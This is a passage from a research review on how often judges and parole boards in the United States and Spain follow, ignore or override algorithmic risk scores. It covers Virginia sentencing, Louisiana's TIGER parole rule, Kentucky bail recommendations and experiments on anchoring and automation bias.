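In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that Virginia's tool brought no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in incarceration. Moving prison places from low-risk to high-risk people should reduce crime, at least while the high-risk people are inside, but the share of offenders convicted of another felony within three years rose by about 0.8 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no change. Some other versions of the calculation show a slight fall in new charges over five to seven years, but sentences in that group had also become a little longer, which could explain the fall.

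Stevenson and Doleac attribute this partly to the leniency towards young people, since a court that will not lock up the young cannot make full use of a tool that relies heavily on age. The tool was also weak, so a judge who ignored its score lost little information. It ranked a reoffender above a non-reoffender 58% of the time, compared with 68% for the Dutch OxRec. A more complex model that the two researchers built reached only 59%. The people in the sample were hard to rank because they had all committed fairly similar non-violent offences.

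### The effect faded

The jump in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years. It had shrunk by 2005, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. Courts gave alternatives to 45–50% of low-risk offenders in the early years and to 35–40% in later years, up to 2017.

Virginia's courts relied on the tool less as they got used to it, as Kentucky's bail judges had done. This contradicts the common fear that decision-makers lean on such tools more over time. The decline may have come because the tool attracted more attention when it was new and the state was training people to use it, or because judges tried it and did not find it useful.

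### What Virginia's judges say

The commission's records for the 2016 financial year show how often courts still agreed with the tool. Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, published the following counts for the 7,416 offenders with a completed form:

| | Tool: low risk, alternative recommended | Tool: higher risk, no recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Court gave an alternative | 1,433 (42%) | 941 (23%) |
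| Court gave no alternative | 1,963 (58%) | 3,079 (77%) |

If we count the second column as a recommendation for the ordinary sentence, courts agreed with the tool in 61% of cases. That is not far above the 52% or so we would expect by chance if courts had handed out the same number of alternatives without regard to the tool.

Judges varied widely around this average. Some gave an alternative to 7% of their low-risk offenders, and others to 85%. A few of the extreme rates may come from judges who had only a handful of these cases, but rates also ranged from 22% to 67% across whole judicial districts. The effect of a Virginia offender's risk level therefore depended heavily on the judge and the district.

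Garrett and Monahan also sent a survey to all 161 judges of Virginia's felony courts, and 85 replied between November 2017 and January 2018. About eight in ten thought that a sentence for a drug or property offence should depend partly on the risk of reoffending. About half said they always or almost always considered the tool's result, and another third said they usually did. Half said they relied equally on the tool and their own experience, and about a third said they relied mainly on experience. One judge, who compared the tool to psychics, reported paying very little attention to the worksheets.

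A judge can consider a recommendation and still reject it, so the survey does not necessarily contradict the court records, in which low-risk offenders usually got no alternative to custody. Many judges had a practical reason to reject recommendations. Seven in ten called the local alternatives, such as drug treatment, less than adequate, and one reported a 13-week wait for a first interview with the local mental health service. In a related analysis, Garrett and Monahan found that districts with more treatment services also imposed more sentences without jail.

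When a judge does not follow a low risk score, the records don't show whether the judge distrusted the tool or accepted the score but had no programme to send the person to. The records would be equally unclear for a sentence adjustment judge who agreed with a low risk level but could not find a place in an open centre.

Ignorance of the tool may also be part of the reason. The commission's training on it was two slides in a 26-slide presentation for new judges. Almost half of the judges who received the survey did not reply, so the answers may not be typical.

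### The same risk information, opposite results

An experiment with 340 judges suggests that a risk score can change decisions in ways that don't show up in an average. In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), Skeem, Scurich and Monahan asked judges to sentence an invented defendant for a drug offence. They randomly varied only whether the defendant was fairly poor or fairly well off and whether the file contained risk assessment information. The poorer defendant had dropped out of high school and did casual construction work, while the richer one was a computer technician with a degree. The risk information, when included, was the same for both and rated them as medium to high risk.

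Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a summary of the experiment, gives the chance that a judge would choose prison or jail:

| Defendant | Without risk information | With risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Richer | 59.5% | 44.4% |

The average rate for the two defendants is about 53% with or without the risk information. A study that did not record the defendants' circumstances would have shown no effect, even though the information moved each defendant's rate by about 15 points, in opposite directions.

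Skeem and her colleagues think that judges saw poverty as partly excusing the offence until the file drew their attention to risk, and then as a reason to expect another offence. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, but the figures fit it.

The judges did not rubber-stamp the risk level, or they would have treated both defendants alike. They did not review it carefully either, because the same information led them in opposite directions. The researchers warn that the experiment probably overstates what happens in court, because they chose a borderline case, where prejudice has the most room to affect the decision, and because real judges meet the defendant and read a fuller file. The finding is still relevant to prison leave, where a judge can read a prisoner's lack of a job, savings or family home as evidence of either hardship or risk.

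### Pennsylvania's unread recommendation

Pennsylvania's legislature ordered a sentencing tool in 2010, and courts received it in July 2020. It adds up points for facts such as age, gender and previous convictions to give a score from 0 to 18, which estimates the risk of another conviction within three years of release. The judge does not see the score. The sentencing form shows "Additional Information" if the risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. "Additional Information" is a suggestion that the judge order a pre-sentence report on the defendant's background, which might support an alternative to prison.

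For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges in five counties, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. Only two judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected their decision to order a report. Five judges called it "useless" or "worthless". Several asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form, and one telephoned a supervising judge during the interview because it seemed impossible that the county had such a tool.

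Researchers usually attribute such neglect to distrust of algorithms or fear of losing professional control. Pruss argues that the organisation of the courts explains more, and she points to three causes.

- Each county had settled habits about pre-sentence reports. Some judges ordered one for every trial case and others almost never did, and none wanted to change. In many counties the report contained little that a judge could not learn by talking to the defendant.
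- The commission had weakened the tool. Between 2017 and 2019 it received more than 100 mostly hostile public statements, many of them about racial bias. It responded by removing the most disputed parts, including the display of the score. What remained was less objectionable, but also less useful.
- Judges had heard little about the tool. The planned training coincided with the start of the pandemic, and the state's training of judges is weak in general. One judge was attending an online training session in the background while talking to Pruss.

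Her best evidence comes from four judges who strongly supported risk assessment in other settings. Only one of them regularly consulted this tool, so distrust of algorithms cannot explain why the other three didn't. About half of the judges interviewed objected that a formula ignores the defendant's humanity, and some worried about racial bias, but they usually raised these points later in the interview, as additional reasons.

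The sample is small, and only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part. She discloses her involvement in campaigns against such technology, and she uses her findings to argue that states should abandon these tools. However, the commission reached the same result from its own data, which showed no change in how often judges ordered reports after the tool was introduced. The judges who agreed to an interview were also probably better informed than most, since some who declined said they knew nothing about the tool.

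Pennsylvania is still a poor test of whether judges rubber-stamp risk levels, because the form did not give them one. It used the same two words for low-risk and high-risk defendants, and a judge who followed them would only have ordered a report. Some judges had a good reason not to order one. A report can take 60 days or more, so a low-risk defendant facing a short sentence might spend longer in jail waiting for it. The case does show that a tool's output can be in every file without judges reading it, so the presence of a score is not evidence that it had any influence.

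### Parole boards that could disagree

A parole board, like a sentence adjustment judge, deals with someone whom another court has already sentenced. It often has to judge how far a prisoner has changed, as well as the risk of release. Good measurements of how often boards follow scores are rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi identify only one criminal justice tool in use that relies on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Richard Berk's 2017 evaluation found that the tool's forecasts did not seem to change the share of prisoners released, but did seem to change which prisoners got out. The board was evidently paying some attention to the forecasts, but these results don't measure how often its decisions matched them.

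For Louisiana's parole board, there are accounts from former members. The state's prison department and Louisiana State University (LSU) built the board's tool, TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), with a $1.75 million federal grant. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, says it was meant to find the prisoners who most needed treatment, counselling or job training. The department began using the scores in the parole process in 2018. By 2021, according to an article LSU published that year, every prisoner in the state had a score.

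Former board members told ProPublica, which investigated the tool with the news site Verite News in April 2025, that members treated the score differently. Some refused parole to anyone with a moderate or high risk level. Tony Marabella, a former criminal court judge who sat on the board until 2024, did not consider a moderate level a reason to refuse parole. He gave more weight to a prisoner's disciplinary record and completed courses, and to the views of the warden and the victims.

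In 2021, a parole board that had the power to disagree with TIGER's scores voted unanimously to release Alonzo Allen, whom TIGER had rated a moderate risk. Allen was serving 40 years for drug offences and carrying a gun, and his parole had been revoked twice. At his hearing, the prison warden described how hard he had worked on his addiction, and said that he had kept taking courses after they could no longer shorten his sentence. Before the vote, a board member asked, "Is it possible that this instrument might be wrong?" When ProPublica spoke to Allen almost four years later, he was working as a truck driver and had not broken the terms of his parole.

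One good outcome does not show that the board judged risk better than the tool, since most people whom a tool rates as moderate risk do not reoffend. But the board did review the case independently and was free to release him.

### A board that the law forbids to disagree

In 2024, Louisiana's legislature abolished parole for nearly everyone who commits a crime after 1 August of that year. For people already in prison, a second law allows parole only if the state's risk assessment tool, TIGER, rates them low risk, so the parole board can no longer release anyone with a higher rating. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, were rated moderate or high risk, although some of them could not have applied for parole anyway. Seven experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to exclude prisoners from parole automatically.

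Calvin Alexander, whose risk level and criminal history were similar to Allen's, was one of those excluded. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had completed anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. His hearing was set for September 2024, but two months before it, officials told him by letter that his moderate risk level made him ineligible. The board cancelled at least 70 hearings for this reason between 1 August and 13 December 2024.

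Nothing Alexander did in prison could have improved his TIGER score, because TIGER relies mostly on static factors, such as age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole violations. It does not count prison courses or good behaviour. One fact against him was that he had violated parole on a 1994 conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew.

Louisiana's board has no decision to make about a prisoner rated moderate, because the legislature made it in advance for the whole group. The board is not rubber-stamping the score, since it has no power to reject it. Better training, more time or an appeal court that demands reasons might change the behaviour of a board that has that power and doesn't use it, but the members of Louisiana's board could be as careful as Marabella without making any difference. The person with the most influence in an individual case is now whoever enters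 the prisoner's details into the program.

A mistake also has different consequences in the two situations. If staff wrongly record a parole violation, a prisoner facing a deferential board can point out the error at the hearing, though the board may not listen. In Louisiana, the error prevents the hearing. An agreement rate would also be useless there, because the law requires the board to follow every moderate and high risk level, so the rate for those levels would be 100% whatever its members thought.

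Under the law, a low risk level only gets a prisoner a hearing. The board can still refuse parole, and release now needs a unanimous vote. The number of people paroled fell from an average of 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect. The risk rule cannot account for the whole fall. The state also began requiring prisoners to go three years without a disciplinary offence, up from one, according to a January 2026 report by ProPublica, and the governor appointed five new members to the seven-member board.

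The state has also set the score aside when it wanted to. In August 2025 the board held hearings to parole prisoners for deportation and did not have to apply the low-risk requirement, ProPublica reported that November. The board's executive director explained that such parole is fundamentally different from releasing someone into the community. That distinction is fair, but the exemption confirms that the automatic bar is a policy choice and does not follow from the tool.

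Louisiana's law may be unconstitutional. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that it appears to increase punishments after the crime, which the US Constitution forbids. Courts have traditionally treated the chance of parole as part of the sentence, and prisoners who lose that chance under the law cannot regain it by behaving well. ProPublica's 2025 investigation reported these doubts but no lawsuit that would test them. The parole board's annual reports do not support the claim by the law's supporters that it would clear a backlog of hopeless applications, since the number of cases the board heard fell by 40% between 2016 and 2023.

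### New York's duty to explain

Since 2017, section 8002.2 of New York's parole regulations has required the parole board to be guided by the results of the prison department's risk and needs assessment, for which the department uses a commercial tool called COMPAS. The board may disagree with those results, but if it departs from them in refusing release, it must name the scale it departed from and give a reason specific to the prisoner.

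New York's rule requires a parole board to justify departing from a risk score only when it refuses release, which makes it harder to keep a low-risk prisoner inside. In Spain, the duty to give special reasons falls mainly on prison staff who favour leave, so it is harder to let a prisoner with a high score out. Both rules leave the decision-maker free to disagree with the score.

New York's parole board must explain departures from the risk score, but the state's parole law also allows it to refuse release if release would make light of the crime and so undermine respect for the law. The board can therefore accept that a prisoner is low risk, refuse release because the offence was serious, and maintain that it has not departed from the score. The duty to explain would then not apply, even though the low score made no difference to the result.

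### Which scores do decision-makers follow?

Decision-makers in American sentencing do not generally rubber-stamp risk scores. Virginia's courts rejected most recommendations for leniency, Pennsylvania's judges overlooked theirs, and the former Louisiana board members disagreed about how much a score should count. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research from several fields in 2026 and concluded that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. Their review was not exhaustive, and nearly all the evidence comes from the United States.

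This may not apply to sentence adjustment judges. A sentencing judge has to decide how much punishment a crime deserves. A risk score has no bearing on that question, so the judge has an obvious reason to depart from the score. When a prisoner asks a sentence adjustment judge for a weekend at home, the sentencing court has already dealt with punishment, and the main issue left is often risk. A judge who disagrees with the score then has to dispute its assessment of the prisoner's risk.

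In the 2016 Virginia figures, courts went against the tool 2,904 times, if we again count a missing tick as advice against an alternative. In about two thirds of those cases (1,963), the court was stricter than the tool's recommendation. Courts followed 42% of the results that favoured leniency and 77% of those that did not. The shortage of treatment places explains some of this difference, and so does the fact that most offenders received the ordinary sentence whatever their score. But we would also expect such a difference if decision-makers worry more about wrongly releasing someone than about wrongly holding someone.

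This makes the American evidence easier to reconcile with the Spanish appeal rulings, in which courts mostly cited the risk table when they refused leave. American sentencing tools often recommend leniency, and courts often ignore those recommendations. The Spanish table rarely gives a low result, so following it usually means refusing leave. A court could therefore disregard the American tools and defer to the Spanish table without changing its habits. Studies of sentence adjustment judges should report separately how often judges follow high and low scores.

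## Why would a judge adopt a score without checking it?

One reason to adopt a score without checking it is fear of blame. If a judge grants leave to a prisoner rated high-risk and the prisoner reoffends, people will ask why the judge ignored the warning, but if the judge refuses, nobody can show that the prisoner would have come back without incident. A judge may also want to avoid explaining a departure from the score, lack the information or time to check it, or trust numbers too much. Most of the evidence is about American bail judges, who decide faster than sentence adjustment judges and usually know less about the person.

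### Blame for a release

Many of the judges Esthappan interviewed feared releasing someone who would then hurt somebody. Judges in one county spoke of a "rule" named after the local newspaper, which meant they didn't want to appear in it the next day because of a decision they had made. He found no comparable public pressure over low-risk people judges had detained. He concludes that it is politically risky for a judge to release someone despite a high score, but not to be harsher than the score recommends.

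Some of these judges must win elections, while French and Spanish judges do not, so the pressure may be weaker in Europe. It still exists there, as one of the Catalan appeal judges mentioned the media attention that would follow a bad outcome after a high RisCanvi level.

Esthappan also cites a 2023 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in which bail judges were more likely to override the score with a harsher decision after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime while on release. That arrest did not change the risk posed by the next defendant. Fear of blame would explain the harsher decisions, although the news may also have made judges think violence was more likely.

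The public may give a judge much of the credit for reviewing an algorithm's recommendation even if the review was superficial. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to assess sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's. The difference disappeared when a human consulted the algorithm and kept the final say, even if the human hardly examined the recommendation, but it disappeared completely only among white and conservative participants.

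### Kentucky's bail recommendations

The strongest evidence on blame comes from a change in Kentucky's bail law. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Within 24 hours of a person's arrival in jail, a court officer described the case to a judge by telephone, and the judge took a few minutes to decide whether the person had to put up money to be released. The officer could also mention a risk level, which came from a checklist with a maximum of 24 points. Judges heard the level but not the points, with up to 5 points counting as low, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high.

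On 8 June 2011, a new law began to recommend release without money (lenient bail) for everyone with a low or moderate risk level. It made no recommendation for people with a high level and did not change the checklist. A judge who disagreed only had to give the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

Albright uses this change to compare two theories. If a recommendation matters only because of the prediction behind it, the law should not have affected judges' decisions, because they could already hear the risk level. If a recommendation also protects judges from blame, they should have become more lenient towards people with low or moderate risk levels.

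In Albright's model, a judge demands money when

P(detention) × cost of detaining < P(misconduct) × cost of misconduct.

Suppose a judge who demands money for a person's release faces a 50% chance that the person cannot pay and stays in jail, which would do 3 units of damage to the judge's reputation. If the judge releases the person without payment, there is a 20% chance that the person reoffends or misses court, which would do 10 units of damage. The expected damage is 1.5 units from demanding money and 2 from leniency, so the judge demands money. If the judge can point to an official recommendation when something goes wrong, the damage from reoffending or a missed court date might fall from 10 units to 6. The expected damage from leniency is then only 1.2 units, so the judge chooses leniency although the person is exactly as risky as before.

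After the law took effect, the rate of lenient bail for people with low and moderate risk levels rose by 15 percentage points relative to people at the high level, from a base of 31%. This increase of about 50% appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

The 50% is an upper limit on the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, and doing so had been optional. Some judges may have become more lenient because they were hearing the level for the first time. Albright separates the two effects in three steps.

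1. People with 13 points and people with 14 are very similar, but after June 2011 only those with 13 got the recommendation. At that cut-off, the chance of lenient bail differed by 12.7 percentage points. Before the law it had already differed by 6.5 points, because of the labels "moderate" and "high" and because people above the cut-off more often had an earlier felony conviction. The remaining 6.2 points are a first estimate of the recommendation's effect.
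2. At the cut-off between low and moderate, the recommendation was the same on both sides, so any difference came from the label. The label made a difference of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. Judges had therefore already been using the level in about 80% of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9).
3. In the other 20% of cases, the label may have been new to the judge. If L is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", the recommendation's own effect is 6.2 − 0.2 × L. L can be at most 8.1 points, so the recommendation's effect lies between 4.6 and 6.2 points.

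Only 16% of people just above the cut-off got lenient bail, so 4.6 to 6.2 points is an increase of 30–40%.

Albright also looked at people arrested for minor offences who had none of the checklist's risk factors. Judges could see without a tool that these people were low risk, yet the share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The recommendation clearly changed decisions, although it gave judges no new information about the person. It is less certain that they followed it to avoid blame. The legislature had recommended leniency in 90% of cases, when judges had been lenient in 32%, and some judges may simply have respected that policy. Comparing judges about to retire with judges facing an election would help show whether they were deferring to the legislature or afraid of blame. Judges also did not follow the recommendation in every case. Leniency rose from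 31% to about 46%, so they still demanded money from more than half of the people it covered.

The evidence from Kentucky's law covers only recommendations to be lenient. Albright expects harsh recommendations to have the reverse effect, leaving a judge who rejects a recommendation to detain more exposed to blame than a judge who never received one. The support for this is anecdotal. For example, a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. Critics objected in part that the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

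A low score gives officials limited protection from blame. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions, most of them in Virginia. Pretrial officers there pass a tool's recommendation to the bail judge and can add their own. Some officers advised against release for people charged with rape or child sexual abuse even when the tool favoured it. One explained, "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me." Another agency printed a disclaimer on every report stating that the recommendation was automatic and did not reflect anyone's professional opinion, because prosecutors had been blaming its officers for the tool's advice.

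### The price of disagreeing

Virginia's pretrial officers must justify in writing any formal departure from the tool, and under state guidelines they should not depart from it in more than 15% of cases. An officer who agrees with the tool writes nothing extra. Spanish prison staff must also give special reasons when they contradict the risk table for leave.

To see how such a rule affects a judge who is short of time, suppose reading a file takes 30 minutes, using a standard text takes 5 minutes, and writing reasons specific to the prisoner takes 35 minutes.

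| Course of action | Only departures need specific reasons | Every decision needs specific reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Agree without reading | 5 minutes | Not possible |
| Read, then agree | 35 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Read, then depart | 65 minutes | 65 minutes |

Under the first rule, disagreeing with the score takes a careful judge 30 minutes longer than agreeing with it. The second rule removes this difference, although a judge determined to rubber-stamp the score could still copy reasons from the prison's report.

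Suppose that one high level in ten is wrong in a way that a judge could detect by reading the file. Under the first rule, a judge can adopt all ten levels in 50 minutes, or read all ten files and correct the wrong level in 380 minutes. The second option takes 330 minutes longer, of which 300 are for reading and only 30 for giving the additional reasons. With these figures, the duty to give reasons does little to explain why a judge doesn't open the file, but more to explain why a judge who has read the file and disagrees adopts the level anyway.

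Riley's interviews support this. Officers who disagreed with the tool sometimes added a note about aggravating or mitigating circumstances instead of formally overriding it, because� notes did not count towards the 15%. One officer admitted revisiting the answers on employment and drug use in borderline cases to see whether changing them would alter the recommendation. The state had questioned another officer about how often he departed from the tool's recommendations. The rule evidently reduced recorded departures, but officers still disagreed with the tool and found other ways to act on their disagreement.

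Martínez Cristóbal (2026) combines the arguments about reasons and blame in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, an article on RisCanvi and on VioGén, a Spanish police tool for domestic violence. He argues that an official who contradicts the program has to justify that decision alone and takes the blame if it goes wrong, while one who obeys can attribute the mistake to the protocol. This is a plausible legal argument, but he presents no new data on how officials behave. He also claims that workers in general accept 70–90% of algorithmic recommendations, but credits the figure only to a source called Vorlux AI.

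For judges, the duty is usually less one-sided, because they have to justify a refusal as well as a grant. But a judge who refuses can cite the high risk level, while a judge who grants has to explain why they did so despite it, and the prosecutor may appeal. Virginia's sentencing judges, who don't have to explain ignoring their tool, ignored most of its recommendations for leniency. That fits the theory, but the courts differ in many other ways, and none of these studies isolated the effect of the duty to give reasons.

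### Nothing to check

A judge who receives only the word "high" has nothing to check. The three Catalan judges had not even received official information about RisCanvi.

For *The Intuitive-Override Model*, DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges at three American courts that had adopted the Public Safety Assessment early. The judges asked for more training, tests of the tool on local data and a realistic idea of how often it is wrong. One judge estimated that judges are right 50% of the time, the tool about 60%, and the two together about 80%. The researchers had not measured these rates. A judge who believes them will be comfortable following the tool without knowing whether that is justified.

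Not knowing enough to check a score doesn't explain why a judge would adopt it. Pennsylvania's sentencing judges knew very little about their tool, and most ignored it. Esthappan found that judges trusted the scores less in the county where they hardly knew the officers who prepared them. The minor cases in Kentucky also count against ignorance as an explanation, because the judges knew everything they needed to know about those defendants and still changed their decisions when the recommendation arrived.

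Lack of information probably matters most when judges also fear blame. A judge who suspects that a high risk level is wrong needs an argument that would withstand an appeal or press criticism, such as an error in one of the items. A judge who cannot see the items has only a feeling that the prisoner is less dangerous than the level suggests, and few judges would want to defend a release on that basis.

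### Five minutes a case

The bail hearings in Esthappan's study lasted between 30 seconds and 15 minutes, most commonly five minutes. One judge received the reports as the clerk was calling the case. In three of the four counties, a shortage of public defenders left many defendants without a lawyer, so judges, already short of time, often lacked basic facts. Pierre Bergeron, a former appeals judge in Ohio, describes similar hearings in The Bail Project's *When Judges Have Little Time and Less Data*: "Most of the time, no evidence is introduced at all."

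In DeMichele and colleagues' study, the judges who most favoured the tool liked it because, on a busy day, it quickly gathered the facts they cared about. They thought it especially useful for less experienced colleagues. They said that in their own cases it mostly confirmed what they had already decided.

Even hurried judges are selective about which scores they follow. One judge Esthappan studied found very high or very low scores helpful, but those in between of little use. Another, whom he calls Judge Garcia, decided six cases in half an hour with a standard script. In the seventh, the police had charged a man with an offence involving a gun with an extra-large magazine, and his lawyer asked for release because of his low score. Judge Garcia interrupted and ordered detention. The judge had no more time for this case than for the others, but one alarming fact outweighed the score.

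A judge who lacks time looks for a shortcut, which may not be the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of bail judges who claimed to weigh many factors but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a two-factor rule best described the decisions of about three quarters of the participants. A hurried sentence adjustment judge might likewise follow the prosecutor or the treatment board and never look at the risk level.

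In sentence adjustment, time pressure depends more on the number of files than on the length of hearings, because the judge often works from a written file and can return to it. The Catalan treatment boards, which make hundreds of decisions a week, are more like the bail courts. Researchers could test the time-pressure explanation by checking whether judges agree with the score more often on days when they have more files to decide.

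### Does seeing a number change the judgement?

Automation bias and anchoring could lead even a judge with plenty of time to follow a score too closely. Anchoring does not depend on trust in the tool, so it can also affect a sceptical judge.

The experiment closest to Spanish prison practice, reported in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (2024), used a model based on RisCanvi. Portela, Castillo and colleagues recruited 609 participants between December 2020 and July 2021. Catalan residents recruited through an online platform for paid research made up 541 of them. The other 68 were students and professionals in data science or in fields such as criminology and psychology, including staff who use RisCanvi at work.

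The researchers built their own model by applying logistic regression to the 23 items RisCanvi uses for violent reoffending, plus age, gender and nationality. It was somewhat more accurate than RisCanvi's own formula. Each participant practised on three cases and learned what had happened in each. They then assessed 11 cases without that feedback, built from the records of several similar prisoners to protect their identity. Participants read the items and estimated the risk that the person would return to prison for a violent offence within two years. Most then saw the model's estimate and could revise their own, while a control group never saw it.

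Participants with a background in criminology or prison work revised 37% of their estimates after seeing the model's, compared with 26% for the online participants and 13% for the data scientists. Expertise in prisons therefore didn't keep people from being influenced by the model. Group discussions afterwards revealed that some of the experts had believed they were using the real RisCanvi, despite instructions to the contrary. This may have made them more willing to follow the model's estimates.

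The model often helped the 68 specialists. They rated a reoffender as riskier than a non-reoffender 64% of the time before seeing its estimate and 71% of the time afterwards, so a revision is not necessarily a sign of bias. They left most of their estimates unchanged. Data scientists said they tended to settle halfway between their own figure and the model's, as we would expect from anchoring. The prison experts sometimes did the same but said they kept their own figure when they felt confident. Several participants slowed down and thought again when the model's estimate differed from theirs.

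Two other results are more worrying. As participants worked through the cases, their initial estimates, made before they saw the model's, moved closer to it. They may have been learning from the model, but their opinion was also becoming less independent. In the second round of the online study, people who expected to see the model's estimate on a percentage scale made worse initial estimates than the control group, ranking pairs correctly 58% of the time against 65%. After seeing the model's estimate, they reached 67%. Portela and colleagues suggest that people made less effort because they knew help was coming. If so, most of the apparent benefit only returned them to the accuracy they could have reached alone. The control group had just 17 members, so this second result needs a larger test.

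The participants were not deciding real cases, and they gave their own estimates before seeing the model's, whereas judges usually see the score first. A judge who reads "high" on the first page of a report has no earlier estimate to defend, and neither did the Dutch probation officers whose software showed the OxRec result before they entered their conclusion. Anchoring could be stronger in those situations.

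An experiment outside the courts suggests that people may be worse at correcting a harsh error when they think a machine made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with deliberately wrong marks, each randomly labelled as given by a human or an AI. When the mark was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the objective rating if the label was "AI". When the mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. The experts were not deciding whether to release a prisoner, so fear of a violent crime can't explain the result.

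The evidence for automation bias is weaker among judges. In the recent field trials in Dane County and Utah, seeing the score raised judges' agreement with it by only about six percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence so far does not suggest that judges over-rely on the tools or treat them as mental shortcuts. The fading influence of Virginia's tool supports their conclusion. In experiments, however, numbers do anchor judges' decisions. The six-point average could also include a few judges who follow the score almost every time.

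### High scores or every score?

The explanations differ in what they predict for low scores.

| Explanation | When the level is high | When the level is low |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | The judge follows it | The judge follows it only if it gives enough protection |
| One-sided reasons | The judge follows it if release would need special reasons | The judge follows it if refusal would need special reasons |
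| Lack of means | The judge cannot check it | The judge cannot check it |
| Lack of time | The judge follows it unless another shortcut is handier | The same |
| Automation bias and anchoring | The judge moves towards it | The judge moves towards it, perhaps less |

Virginia's sentencing courts followed their risk tool less often when it favoured leniency. Fear of blame would lead to such a gap, while lack of time and anchoring would not, although a shortage of treatment places also contributed. In Spain, some appeal courts refused prison leave even when the risk table showed only a "normal" risk. Too much trust in the table cannot explain these refusals, but the courts may have feared blame or sincerely believed that even a normal risk was too high.

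Judges might also respond less to a tool as the share of "high risk" results grows. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* includes a model of such a judge, but this behavior is an assumption to be tested. It does not obviously fit the Spanish appeal courts, which still rely on a table that often gives high results.

The remedy depends on why the judge adopts the score. More time, better training and access to the items behind the score help a judge who wants to check it. Recording an opinion before seeing the score should reduce anchoring. These measures do little for a judge who has read the whole file and believes the prisoner is safe, but refuses leave for fear of bad press. That judge needs protection when a well-reasoned release goes wrong. Such protection would not help a judge who accepts high and low risk levels alike because there are 40 files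 to get through.

Courts could test whether judges adopt scores from fear of blame or lack of time by watching how their decisions shift when conditions change. If a prisoner on leave commits a notorious crime and judges then follow more high risk levels and fewer low ones, while the tool and caseload stay the same, fear of blame is the more likely cause. If a court gains a judge and agreement with the tool falls for both high and low levels, the judges were probably short of time.

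## Do judges who depart from the score decide better?

Bail judges who depart from the score mostly do not decide better. In the best study, nine in ten judges who could override an algorithm made worse decisions than the algorithm would have made alone. If sentence adjustment judges are like them, a judge who adopts the risk level without much thought may do less harm than a conscientious colleague who keeps departing from it. But those bail judges had a well-maintained tool and could consider only risk, while decisions about prison leave can involve a less well-maintained tool and factors other than risk.

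### Sixty-two judges and one algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analysed 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large city in the eastern United States between October 2016 and March 2020. A tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended jail for anyone who scored 6 for new arrest. Judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its jail recommendations, or 18% of all recommendations.

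An override is not necessarily a mistake, because the judge may simply be stricter or more lenient than the tool's designers. To set this aside, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of the 80 miss court or face a new arrest. If the judge had instead released the 80 people with the lowest scores, perhaps only 11 would have done so. The judge's choices then cost two extra incidents, however strict or lenient the judge is. In symbols, the measure is

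Δ = M(judge) − M(tool at the judge's release rate),

where M is the share of released people who miss court or face a new arrest. A positive Δ means that the judge's departures made things worse.

Some of the 80 people with the lowest scores stayed in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. They may have differed from released people with the same scores, since the judge may have noticed something that the tool missed. But the court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers used this in four steps.

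1. They took everyone with a score at or below a given cut-off. For each judge, they plotted the share released against the share of released people who then missed court or faced a new arrest.
2. They drew a straight line through the judges' points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The value there estimates how the whole group would have behaved if judges had released everyone.
3. They repeated this at other cut-offs, which gave them an estimate for the tool at every judge's release rate.
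4. They subtracted the tool's estimated rate from the judge's actual rate and corrected for chance, which matters most for judges with few cases.

On average, the judges' rate was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than the tool's. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The 69% estimate is much less precise, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all.

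This result depends on extending the line. If the analysis didn't use the random assignment of judges, the same data would fit any share of underperforming judges from 0% to 98%. Angelova and colleagues therefore also extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made the best and worst assumptions about everyone else. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool.

The defendants whom judges detained may have been less risky than those they released. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released missed court or were arrested again. If judges had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%, which implies a rate of about 9% among the people they detained. This is only suggestive, because the margin of error around the 14.7% is wide enough to raise the 9% to about 20%.

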